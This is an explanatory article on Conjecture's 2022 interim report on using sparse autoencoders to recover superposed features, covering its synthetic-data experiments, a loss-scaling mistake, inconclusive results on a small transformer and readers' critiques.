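# The December 2022 interim report on taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders

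## Superposition and the search for a way to undo it, up to late 2022

*[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* is a set of early results by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI company Conjecture. They posted it in mid-December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. They built an artificial dataset out of known components and showed that a sparse autoencoder, a very simple kind of neural network, could recover those components from the data alone. The same method gave unclear results on a small language model.

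The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain what a neural network does by analyzing its internal workings. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every word or word fragment. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

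### Features and superposition

Neural networks would be easier to interpret if every neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons in image-recognition networks come close, such as those that respond only to curves. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, that such monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things (say, legal phrases, Korean text and phone numbers). An observer who sees that a polysemantic neuron is active learns little about what the network has detected.

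Interpretability researchers therefore look for features instead of neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. The best-known evidence for such directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In this view, an activation vector is the sum of the directions of all active features, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. For two active features with directions W1 and W2 and strengths x1 and x2, the vector is x1·W1 + x2·W2. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had no firm definition of which properties count as features. They wanted to include "cat" and "car" but exclude "cat plus car". Counting any function of the input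 as a feature would include all three, while requiring that humans understand the property would exclude properties that a network has discovered and people have not. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to each other. For example, a two-dimensional activation space could represent French text along (1, 0), legal text along (0, 1) and computer code along (0.6, 0.8), all vectors of length one. If only one feature can be active at a time, the activation vector (3, 4) must mean code with a strength of 5. If two can be active together, the same vector could also mean a French legal text, with French at 3 and law at 4, and the vector alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Fitting these three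 features into two dimensions therefore depends on only one being active at a time.

A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so real networks have room for far more features than dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too. If each feature is rare, features are rarely active together, and the nonlinear parts of the network can filter out much of the interference. Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in tiny networks that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of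 the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over from these toy models to real networks. Still, superposition would neatly explain polysemantic neurons, since with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. It would also be a problem for safety research. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day support claims such as "this model will not deliberately deceive", but under superposition a list of the model's neurons can't serve as that list.

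### Sparse coding, the L1 penalty and the autoencoder

The standard tools for finding structure in high-dimensional data do not help. Principal component analysis, probably the most common, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. In an N-dimensional space it returns at most N directions. In the French, law and code example it would return two, so it would miss at least one feature however much data it had. Undoing superposition requires an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than the space has dimensions.

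In general that problem has no unique answer, but it can have one if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose a researcher collects thousands of activation vectors from the two-dimensional example, and only one feature is active in each. The points then fall on three lines running out from the origin, and each line gives the direction of one feature. If all three features were active in every text, the points would fill a region of the plane and the lines would no longer be visible.

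Sparse coding methods exploit this. Their classic source is a 1996 paper on natural images by the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, "Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties...". Olshausen and Field searched for a set of small image patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build any patch of a natural photograph. The patterns they found were mostly short edges at particular places and angles, much like the stimuli that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. The learned set of directions is called a "dictionary", so the search for it is also called dictionary learning.

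Sparse coding looks for explanations with few active elements. Minimizing the number of active elements directly requires an intractable search, so most methods use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths. For the earlier vector (3, 4), the L1 penalty is 5 for code alone and 3 + 4 = 7 for French plus law, so the method chooses code. A penalty on squared strengths would instead favor spreading the activity across features. The two explanations would tie at 25, and the lowest penalty, 12.5, would come from activating all three features (French at 1.5, law at 2 and code at 2.5). However, the L1 penalty gives the right answer only when the true explanation is sparse, so a French legal text that produced (3, 4) would be misidentified as computer code.

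An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The encoder turns the input into the activations of a hidden layer, and the decoder rebuilds the input from those activations. Engineers usually make the hidden layer narrow to force the network to compress the input. The kind of sparse autoencoder that Conjecture used instead has more hidden units than input dimensions, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each hidden unit has its own direction in the decoder, which the network adds to the output in proportion to the unit's activation. These directions make up the dictionary, and if the method works, they are also the features.

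### The options in autumn 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* appeared in September 2022 and set out three ways of dealing with superposition. One was to create models without it. This was easy in the toy networks, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations during training removed superposition but worsened performance. The loss in performance could be large in a language model, because so many of the things it learns about are rare. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since language models have information about them even though they are only modestly well known and presumably turn up less than once in a million word fragments. They thought that models that activate only a few blocks of neurons for each input might have room for a neuron for every feature, but left open how well this could work.

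Another way was to leave the model as it is and apply sparse coding to its activations after training. This cannot damage the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for, and nothing in training has limited how tightly the model packs them. The problem would also be very large. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of activations for millions of neurons on billions of word fragments, and a dictionary with perhaps a thousand times as many entries as there are neurons. The third way was to change the model enough to reduce superposition, then use dictionary learning on what is left. They believed that all three would work for toy models but looked very difficult for modern language models if the models had to stay competitive.

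Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) had already applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They used BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. In each round, they held the dictionary fixed while an iterative algorithm searched for non-negative strengths that rebuilt a batch of 200 vectors with a low L1 penalty. They then held those strengths fixed and adjusted the dictionary. After 200,000 rounds, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card, they looked at the words on which each direction was most active.

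Many of the directions were interpretable. One responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country". A simple classifier using only the strength of that direction in layer 4 separated the verb from other uses of the word with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Among its 200 strongest examples in each layer, the share that fitted this description was 0% in layer 6, 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10.

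This was good evidence that sparse coding finds something in a transformer, but weaker evidence that it finds the model's own features. Yun and colleagues judged most directions by their strongest examples, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that neurons often look clean on such examples but respond to other things at lower strengths. The test on "left" avoids this problem because it used every occurrence of the word in a hand-labelled collection of texts, but it covers only one word. Most importantly, there was no known list of BERT's features to check the results against. If a dictionary had rebuilt the activations well from directions other than those BERT uses, these methods might not have shown it.

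### Reasons to expect failure, and two results that pointed the other way

Before the experiment, the researchers at Conjecture worried that an autoencoder might reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong directions. A couple of other researchers working on the problem didn't think success was obvious either.

In the two-dimensional example, a dictionary that contains only French and law can rebuild every vector that the three features produce without error, even though it misses code entirely. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features, so the method depends on the sparsity penalty to find them. The penalty can also favor the wrong features. If French and law often occurred together, a single direction for "French legal text" would incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones.

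There was also reason to doubt that the encoder of a one-layer autoencoder could find the strengths accurately. Yun and colleagues ran up to a thousand steps of search to find them for each batch, whereas the encoder has a single step, in which it takes a weighted sum, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. In the example, the code arrow is a sum of positive amounts of the French and law arrows, so any weighted sum that is positive for code must also be positive for French or for law. A negative offset can suppress this false signal up to a point, but it also removes weak signals for code. The false signals are smaller when the directions are nearly perpendicular in a large space, but nobody could say beforehand whether they would be small enough.

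Against this, Conjecture cited two pieces of theory. One was a proof in Wright and Ma's textbook *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models* (2020) about recovering a sparse list of strengths x from a shorter list of measurements y = Ax. Suppose that A is a random matrix and that x has n entries, at most k of them nonzero. Then, among the x that fit the measurements, choosing the one with the smallest L1 norm returns the true x with high probability, if there are enough measurements. One of the better bounds they quote is 8k·log(n/k) + 12k. For five active features out of 512, this comes to about 245 measurements, so a space with fewer than half as many dimensions as features would be enough. This is a strong result, but for an easier problem than interpreting a network, because the proof assumes that A, which corresponds to the dictionary, is known. In a network the dictionary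 is unknown, and the book leaves learning representations from data to a later chapter on other methods.

The other piece of theory came from neuroscience. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, asked why single brain cells so often track single properties of the world. They proved that this can happen when activity cannot be negative and the network must keep its total squared activity low. Take a neuron whose activity is 0.8 times one factor minus 0.6 times another, where both factors vary independently between −1 and 1. The sum can fall as low as −1.4, so the neuron needs a constant baseline of 1.4 to avoid negative activity. A neuron that varies just as much but follows only one factor needs a baseline of 1. Mixing factors therefore raises total squared activity, which is lowest when each neuron follows one factor. In simulations,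 autoencoders with these constraints also learned to represent one factor per neuron.

Conjecture overstated this result when it described it as a demonstration that autoencoders recover the true features under constraints that include sparsity and non-negativity. Whittington and colleagues penalized squared activity rather than the L1 norm, and they reported that the effect in their networks came from non-negativity, not from sparsity constraints. Their theorem about data in which the factors are already mixed also requires at least as many neurons as factors and at least as many input dimensions as neurons, which rules out superposition. After Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof, they added the assumption that the neurons' activity is a linear function of the factors, and gave a counterexample to show that the theorem is false without it. An encoder that sets negative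 outputs to zero does not generally meet that assumption.

Neither work gave a guarantee for an unknown dictionary with more features than dimensions, and there was no list of a language model's true features to check the answer against. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge worked around the missing list by making up the features themselves.

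## The experiment on artificial data

### Building the dataset

Conjecture wanted data that resembled the activations of a real network but came from known features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began by drawing 512 random vectors of length one in a space of 256 dimensions. These were the ground truth features that the autoencoder would have to find. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For two random directions in 256 dimensions it is typically about 0.06 above or below zero, so the features were nearly at right angles to each other.

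Each data point is a sum of a few features. On average about 5 of the 512 are active, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One point might be 0.7 times feature 12, plus 0.2 times feature 90, plus 0.9 times feature 301. The autoencoder receives only the 256 numbers that result.

Some features of real text are surely much more common than others. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* (2024), a later rerun of the experiment, gives the example that French text is probably far more common than a particular piece of Python syntax. Conjecture therefore made the features' probabilities fall exponentially down the list, then rescaled them to keep the average at 5 active features per data point. In the rerun, each feature was 0.99 times as likely as the one before. At that rate, the first feature would be active in roughly 1 data point in 20 and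 the last in roughly 1 in 3,400.

Conjecture also wanted some features to occur together. The researchers drew 512 numbers from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with random correlations between the dimensions. They replaced each number with the fraction of the standard bell curve that lies below it, so −1 became 0.16, 0 became 0.5 and 1 became 0.84. After the exponential decay and the rescaling, these values were the features' probabilities of occurring.

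One commenter objected that this correlates only the probabilities. Once the probabilities of two features are known, finding that one feature is active tells an observer nothing about the other. Conjecture agreed. How much this matters depends on how often the researchers drew the probabilities. The post describes taking "a single sample" from the normal distribution and mentions no fresh draw for each data point. If they used one draw for the whole dataset, the features occurred together no more often than they would by chance, and the step only made some features more common than others. A fresh draw for every point would have made features occur together more often, but not by much. Two numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average product of 1/4 if they are independent and 1/3 if they are always equal, so even perfectly correlated probabilities would make two features coincide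 only about a third more often than chance. Either way, the experiment barely tested whether an autoencoder would merge features that often occur together.

Another reader asked why the researchers had placed the features by hand instead of training a small network to pack them into fewer dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues had done, and using its arrangement. Conjecture replied that such a network spreads its features about as far apart as possible, that random directions in 256 dimensions are almost as far apart, and that using them avoids training another large matrix. After more comments, the researchers became less confident that their data were natural enough, though they weren't sure this mattered for the experiment. Tristan Hume, who had worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote that a team at Anthropic was already training autoencoders for the same purpose, using simpler artificial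 data in which all features were equally common and uncorrelated.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The encoder computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the data point, W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of learned offsets. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The output c is a list of J coefficients, one for each hidden unit, and J was 512 unless Conjecture was deliberately varying it. The decoder multiplies c by a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary elements, to get the reconstruction Dc.

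Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize

(1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)‖c‖₁

where h is the number of dimensions, here 256. The first term is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the average coefficient multiplied by α, the L1 penalty coefficient. Nothing in this formula refers to the true features, so if the columns of D come to match them, the network has found them from the data alone.

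Conjecture forced every column of D to have length one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving all the coefficients and doubling the length of every column. Repeating this would make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the coefficients any sparser.

A rough estimate suggests that false signals are manageable in these data, although the encoder's single step was one of the reasons to expect failure. If a hidden unit simply measures how far the input points along its feature, five other active features will together give a false reading of about 0.08 in either direction, while a feature that is present has an average strength of 0.5. A modest negative offset is enough to remove most of the false readings.

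### Scoring the recovery

To compare the dictionary with the true features, Conjecture used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For G true features f and dictionary elements d, all of length one,

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_f max_d (d · f)

The score averages each true feature's cosine similarity to its closest dictionary element. The order and size of the dictionary therefore don't matter.

Suppose a dictionary contains only French and law from the earlier example of French (1, 0), law (0, 1) and code (0.6, 0.8). French and law each have a perfect match and score 1. The closest element to code is law, with a similarity of 0.8. The MMCS is (1 + 1 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.93, even though the dictionary lacks code.

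In 256 dimensions a missing feature lowers the score much more, because the dictionary rarely contains anything close to it. The cosine similarity of two random directions in that space has a standard deviation of 1/16, and the largest of 512 draws from a bell curve is on average about three standard deviations above zero, so a dictionary of 512 random directions should score about 0.19. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), a project by Pierre Peigné that Sharkey supervised, provides a check on this kind of estimate. Peigné worked in 128 dimensions with 256 to 1,024 features, where the same reasoning gives 0.25 to 0.29, and reported that untrained dictionaries started below 0.30.

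Scores well above chance can still be unimpressive, so a convincing recovery has to score close to 1. Peigné also filled the dictionary with raw data points, which scored about 0.65 before any training, presumably because a data point often lies fairly close to its strongest feature. *Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* tested standard methods on data with Conjecture's dimensions. K-means, which sorts data points into clusters, scored 0.56 to 0.59. Principal component analysis and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, scored 0.17 to 0.19, no better than random directions.

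The score uses only the best match for each true feature, so a dictionary that contains every feature still scores 1 if it also contains any number of duplicates or meaningless directions. Conjecture acknowledged the problem with duplicates and said that a better measure would be needed. Because MMCS is an average, a score of 0.8 could mean that the dictionary found every feature roughly, or that it found three quarters of them perfectly and missed the rest. One group of readers asked for the full distribution of similarities for this reason, and Conjecture agreed that it would be useful. MMCS also compares only directions, so a dictionary could score 1 even if the encoder got the strengths of the features wrong.

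### What the autoencoder recovered

With a dictionary of 512 elements, the autoencoder recovered the true features when the penalty α was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Outside this range, recovery got worse. When α was too high, too few hidden units were active, and at the highest values none were. When α was too low, the autoencoder could still reconstruct the data well but did not find the true features. This confirmed part of what the researchers had feared, but a suitable penalty fixed it.

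The researchers then varied the size of the dictionary with α fixed at 0.1. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the number of true features, though it declined slowly as they grew. This was encouraging because it suggested that researchers studying real networks could simply choose a dictionary that was certain to be large enough. But when Conjecture varied α and the dictionary size together, larger dictionaries needed larger values of α. The researchers therefore had to search for the two settings jointly, and in a real network they would need some sign other than MMCS that the combination was right.

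The post describes the best recovery as almost complete. Peigné reported that dictionaries in a similar setup reached an MMCS of 0.99, both with two features per dimension, the ratio that Conjecture used, and with four. Dictionaries that began as raw data points started far ahead, but those that began with Conjecture's standard initialization, which sets the starting directions at right angles as far as possible, overtook them before reaching 0.99. Peigné suspected that the rare features were learned last. That would explain why the raw data points lost their advantage, since they contain mostly common features.

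*Towards a Probabilistic Disentanglement of Transformer Activations Part 2* compared 48 autoencoders trained on data with correlated features to 48 trained on data with uncorrelated features. Those trained on correlated features reconstructed their data better but had slightly lower MMCS, another case in which better reconstruction came with worse feature recovery.

In an appendix to its post, Conjecture tried another way of getting sparse activity, the denoising autoencoder, which receives an input with random noise added and learns to reproduce the clean version. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2022 that such networks develop sparse features, and Conjecture found that with the right amount of noise they also recover the true ones. This test was easier because all features were equally common and uncorrelated. The researchers had hoped that a little noise would widen the range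 of L1 penalties that worked, but it made hardly any difference. They left noise out of the main experiments because its amount had to be set more precisely than α and it usually made MMCS very slightly worse.

### The division by dictionary size

Charlie Steiner, a reader, was puzzled that larger dictionaries needed a larger α. Adding useless elements to a dictionary doesn't change how much worse the reconstruction gets when a useful one is lost, so the penalty should become too strong at the same α. Steiner asked whether the researchers were dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere.

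They were. The penalty used the average of the coefficients, where the usual L1 penalty uses their sum, and Conjecture had left the averaging out of the methods section. The effect is easy to work out for a single feature. Suppose that only one feature is active, with strength a, and that one dictionary element already points exactly along it. If the autoencoder gives that element the coefficient c, the loss is

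(1/h)(a − c)² + (α/J)c

Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = a − αh/(2J)

or zero if that would be negative. The penalty therefore takes a fixed amount, αh/(2J), off the coefficient. With h = 256 and J = 512 this is α/4, and with J = 1,024 it is only α/8. Doubling the dictionary halves the pressure on every coefficient, so α has to double to restore it.

| Dictionary size J | Amount taken off each coefficient at α = 0.1 | α that takes off 0.025 |
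|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.0125 | 0.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.003 | 0.8 |

This explains Steiner's observation that the largest workable α followed a clean power law as the dictionary grew. It may also explain some of the slow decline in recovery when α stayed at 0.1. In a dictionary eight times the original size, an α of 0.1 is as weak a penalty as an α of about 0.0125 in the original, which is below the range that worked there. Recovery was still almost complete, so a weaker penalty seems to be enough in large dictionaries, perhaps because more elements give each feature more chances of a close match.

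The formula doesn't explain why the workable range ended near 0.3 for the original dictionary. At that setting the penalty subtracts only 0.075 from each coefficient, which is hardly enough to suppress features with an average strength of 0.5. Steiner had suggested another idea that could apply here, though Conjecture didn't test it. When the penalty is slightly too strong, the autoencoder may collapse early in training, before it has learned any useful directions, and never recover.

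In their reply to Steiner, the researchers defended the averaging as a practical way to keep the penalty from changing wildly relative to the reconstruction error whenever they changed the dictionary size. That would make sense if a dictionary twice as large had twice as many active elements, but the number of features in the data stays the same. Five active features with an average strength of 0.5 have a total strength of 2.5 whether the dictionary has 512 elements or 1,024. Doubling the dictionary would therefore have left a summed penalty on the correct explanation unchanged, but it cut the averaged penalty in half.

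In a later comment on the Conjecture post, Sharkey called the division by J "pretty silly" and wrote that it had made the right settings harder to find than necessary. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith had identified the problem during the follow-up work in 2023, although Steiner's question had pointed to it soon after the post appeared. The mistake doesn't undermine the finding that the autoencoder recovered the true features, because for any one dictionary size, dividing by J only rescales α. But the interaction between α and dictionary size, which the post presented as a complication of the method, came largely from how the researchers had written the loss.

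### Why the strengths come out too small

By the same formula, the best coefficient for a feature of strength a is always less than a, so even a perfect dictionary will underestimate how active its features are. Replacing the average with a sum doesn't solve this problem. Sharkey made this point in the same later comment, adding that people had observed the effect in practice. A reader who had thought that the L1 penalty was exactly the right tool for sparse reconstruction replied with a minimal example. An autoencoder with a single feature has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer. The correct answer, 2, has a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, but an answer of 1.5 has the lowest possible loss, 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75.

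Because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every coefficient, weak activations lose the largest share of their value. With 512 elements and α at 0.1, a feature with a strength of 1 comes out at 0.975, a loss of 2.5%. A strength of 0.1 comes out at 0.075, a loss of 25%, and anything below 0.025 becomes zero. Lowering α reduces the error, but if α is too low, the autoencoder no longer finds the right directions. The network can't compensate by lengthening its dictionary elements, since they must all have length one.

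MMCS ignores the coefficients, so it can't detect errors in them. The high scores on artificial data are therefore evidence that the method finds the right directions, but not that it measures the features' strengths correctly. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who worked on a later autoencoder with a separate component for deciding which features are active, similarly thinks that training with an L1 penalty seems to teach an encoder well enough which features are present, even though the penalty shrinks their coefficients.

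## The test on a small language model and the limits it showed

Nobody can compute MMCS for a real network, because the score requires a list of the true features. A researcher who trains an autoencoder on a language model still has to choose the penalty α and the dictionary size, and the artificial data had shown that low reconstruction error is a poor guide. Conjecture therefore proposed three signs of good settings that don't require knowing the true features. The researchers wanted several signs so that if some property of real activations made one misleading, the others might still indicate the right settings. They tried the signs first on the artificial data, where they already knew that the right settings were a dictionary of 512 elements and an α between about 0.03 and 0.3.

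### Choosing the settings without known features

One sign is the number of dead neurons, hidden units of the autoencoder that no longer activate on any input. Training can't adjust a unit whose output is always zero, so a dead unit normally stays dead. If the dictionary has fewer elements than there are features, every unit helps the reconstruction. If it has more, the spare units add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction much, and some die. On the artificial data, dead neurons almost never appeared in dictionaries of up to 512 elements, except when α was too high, but they did appear in larger ones. Since either could be the cause, the researchers looked for the largest dictionary and the highest α that together produced no dead neurons. These were 512 elements and an α of 0.177, well inside the range that worked.

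Another sign is what Conjecture called "loss stickiness". As α rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant and then jumps. The L1 part of the loss also has a flat stretch before it falls to zero, at which point no hidden unit activates. Recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. This makes sense if the dictionary contains all the features, because the correct explanation of a data point is then both accurate and sparse, and a somewhat stronger penalty does little damage. If the dictionary is too small, any sparsity makes the reconstruction worse and there is no flat stretch. To compare many settings at once, the researchers took the logarithm of each part of the loss, put both on a common scale and added them. They admitted that the right dictionary size was hard to read from the result. Charlie Steiner called the plot "cursed", and they agreed that looking at each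 part separately would be better.

The last sign is agreement between dictionaries. Conjecture reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match. The researchers computed MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, using the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. Every element of a 512-element dictionary, for example, should have a match in a 1,024-element dictionary. Scores should be lower for a dictionary that is too small, because it has learned blends of features or only the common ones, and for one that is too large, because its spare elements have no counterparts. Agreement should therefore peak at the right size, and the researchers reported that it did.

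Robert Huben, who wrote an explanation of the post and later helped others replicate the work, read the plot differently. The highest agreement seemed to be at half the right size, with α at about 0.18. Huben's explanation was that a small dictionary learns true features rather than blends, starting with the most common. A dictionary of 256 elements would then hold the 256 most common features, all of which would also appear in any larger dictionary. If this is right, high agreement suggests that the features in a dictionary are real, but not that the dictionary is complete. Two autoencoders with the same penalty might also agree because they make the same mistake, such as merging "French" and "legal text" into one direction.

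### Results on the language model

To test the method on a language model, Conjecture's researchers trained a small transformer on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The model had 31 million parameters and six layers, and its design was based on OpenAI's GPT-2. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of 256 numbers that runs through the whole network. Each layer includes an MLP, a block of 1,024 neurons that takes its input from the residual stream. The researchers trained autoencoders to reconstruct the outputs of these neurons, called the MLP activations. The post concentrates on the second layer, which they considered roughly representative of the others.

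None of the three signs was conclusive. No dead neurons appeared in the second layer, even with a dictionary of 102,400 elements. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 elements and had a flat region at around 32,000, but no obvious peaks. It showed the same diagonal boundary as the artificial data, beyond which the penalty was too strong. This similarity means little, because *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a follow-up by outside researchers in June 2023, traced the diagonal to dividing the penalty by dictionary size. When they removed the division, the boundary became vertical.

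Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes had often learned quite different directions. A faint band of higher agreement still appeared, as in the artificial data, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it ended within the range of sizes they tried. They suggested training for longer, or training several dictionaries and averaging the most similar elements.

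An average as low as 0.4 could still mean that about 30% of the elements had an almost perfect match and the rest had none, if the unmatched elements behaved like random directions. In 1,024 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 102,400 others has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. The researchers who replicated the work found this kind of split in a smaller model. With a dictionary of 512 elements, most had a nearly identical counterpart in larger dictionaries. With 2,048, most had no counterpart in a dictionary of 4,096, but there were more close matches than with 512, and many of the unmatched elements were never active. It is not known whether the original dictionaries had a similar split.

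The team at Anthropic had the same trouble as Conjecture. Tristan Hume wrote that the team saw clear bends in the loss on artificial data but had not found any on real data, and he called this one of the important unsolved problems.

### The estimate of over 100,000 features

No neurons died in a dictionary of 102,400 elements. If spare neurons die, the model must have more than 100,000 features, or about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of its residual stream. Conjecture pointed out that this was mathematically possible. It might not be surprising either, because the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 word fragments was of a similar size. But the researchers told readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt".

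The inference holds only if spare units reliably die, and there are several reasons to doubt that they did. One reader pointed out that an autoencoder can use many sparse elements to fit noise in the activations, unless it has far more data than parameters. Those units would stay active without representing features. The researchers replied that they had measured the loss only on training data and strongly suspected that they had used too little. They had stored about 15 million activation vectors, or fewer than 150 for each element of the largest dictionary.

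In the first layer, dead neurons did appear in dictionaries of around 10,240 elements. A dictionary ten times larger should have had many more. The researchers weren't sure why it didn't, but suggested that they had not trained the larger dictionaries long enough for units to die.

Dividing the penalty by dictionary size may also have contributed. The penalty reduced each coefficient by α/4 in the main artificial experiment, but it reduces each by only α/200 with 102,400 dictionary elements and 1,024 input dimensions. Large dictionaries were therefore under much less pressure to leave units unused, unless α was raised to compensate. This can't be the whole explanation, since large dictionaries developed many dead neurons on the artificial data.

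Even if the total number of features is right, the number per dimension is uncertain. Conjecture describes the autoencoders' inputs as MLP activations, which have 1,024 dimensions, but elsewhere describes the 15 million stored vectors as residual stream vectors, which have 256. A total of 102,400 features would be 400 per dimension with 256 dimensions, but 100 with 1,024.

Sharkey later wrote in a comment on the Conjecture post that many people seemed to have read too much into the figure despite all the qualifications, and that it would have been better to leave out the number or the language model results altogether.

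### Possible causes and readers' criticisms

The researchers listed several reasons why the language model might have behaved differently from the artificial data, including possible faults in the experiment. Even the largest dictionaries might have been too small, or training might have stopped before the directions had settled, even though the loss had almost stopped falling.

The artificial data might also have been too simple. It had only two features per dimension, and the researchers had not tried different levels of correlation or a steeper drop in frequency from the most common features to the rarest. It also lacked background noise, which real activations may contain. The artificial features could point in any direction, whereas MLP activations are usually positive. Conjecture could remove this last difference by using features with only positive entries, or by studying the residual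 stream, whose values can be positive or negative.

A more fundamental possibility was that the language model's features have no fixed directions. The direction for French text, for example, might vary a little from one sentence to the next. Conjecture proposed imitating this in the artificial data by slightly shifting the true features each time they were used. The researchers also considered training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task, which would involve fewer features than natural language. This could show whether the problem came from the number of features or from something about MLP activations in general.

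Several readers thought the artificial data were the problem. Steiner considered two features per dimension too few. Tom Lieberum, a research engineer at DeepMind, agreed because a network with twice as many features as dimensions can arrange them in opposite pairs, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, so that each feature interferes only with its partner. Real networks presumably have much more interference. Lieberum later became less sure of this argument because the researchers had drawn their feature directions at random, which doesn't produce such pairs. Conjecture still accepted the broader point, replying that real networks clearly have strong interference and that this probably explained much of the mismatch.

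Lieberum also asked why the researchers had made the assumptions behind their artificial data, and suggested looking at how real MLP activations are distributed. The researchers liked the idea but had been reluctant to make assumptions specific to MLPs because the method should also work on the residual stream. Lieberum answered that the failure on the language model was evidence that some assumption did not hold for MLPs, but that it was hard to tell which one without knowing what the artificial data were supposed to imitate. If the data imitated real activations more closely, researchers could improve the method on artificial data and expect the improvements to carry over. Lieberum also wondered whether such a small language model had enough parameters, data and training to develop clean features, since even a perfect method would have found little if it did not.

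The reader who had asked why the researchers placed the features by hand also objected that every artificial feature had a strength between 0 and 1, while the features of a real network need not have similar strengths. Conjecture agreed that there was no principled reason for the choice and considered making some features typically weaker than others. Differences in strength could matter a great deal, because the L1 penalty could remove a feature that is always weak. The same reader suggested training a small network to compute with known features in superposition and then trying to recover them, which the researchers saw as a possible middle ground between artificial data and a language model.

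### The cost of larger models

Even if the method worked, it might take too much compute. An autoencoder with 1,024 inputs and 102,400 elements has about 210 million weights, almost seven times as many parameters as the entire language model, and it covers only a single layer. Conjecture feared that if the number of features per dimension stayed this high or grew, extracting the features of the largest models could take more compute than training them. Doing so repeatedly during training, which the researchers thought was important for safety, would be especially hard.

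The researchers expected that they could still find the features of small language models, if such features exist, without a major research effort. But the resources the method needed made building models without superposition look "increasingly attractive" to them. They thought sparse coding could help there too, because such models would probably be very sparse, and it would be useful to know how networks organize sparse features.

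The fear depended heavily on the estimate of over 100,000 features, and researchers have since trained autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4 with much less compute than it took to pretrain the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* plots the autoencoders' compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, on a scale with marks from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. However, the paper also notes that autoencoders need to be very large to recover all the relevant features, so a complete dictionary could take much more compute.

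### The update of April 2023

In January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried again with a much smaller model, and they posted the results at the end of April as slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*. The model was a six-layer transformer with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, and they trained autoencoders on the 64 MLP neurons of its third layer. They also made the artificial data harder, with 512 features in 64 dimensions, or eight per dimension instead of two. The features' frequencies now followed a power law instead of an exponential decay. They stopped using loss stickiness, partly because it had been the hardest sign to use for telling full recovery from partial recovery.

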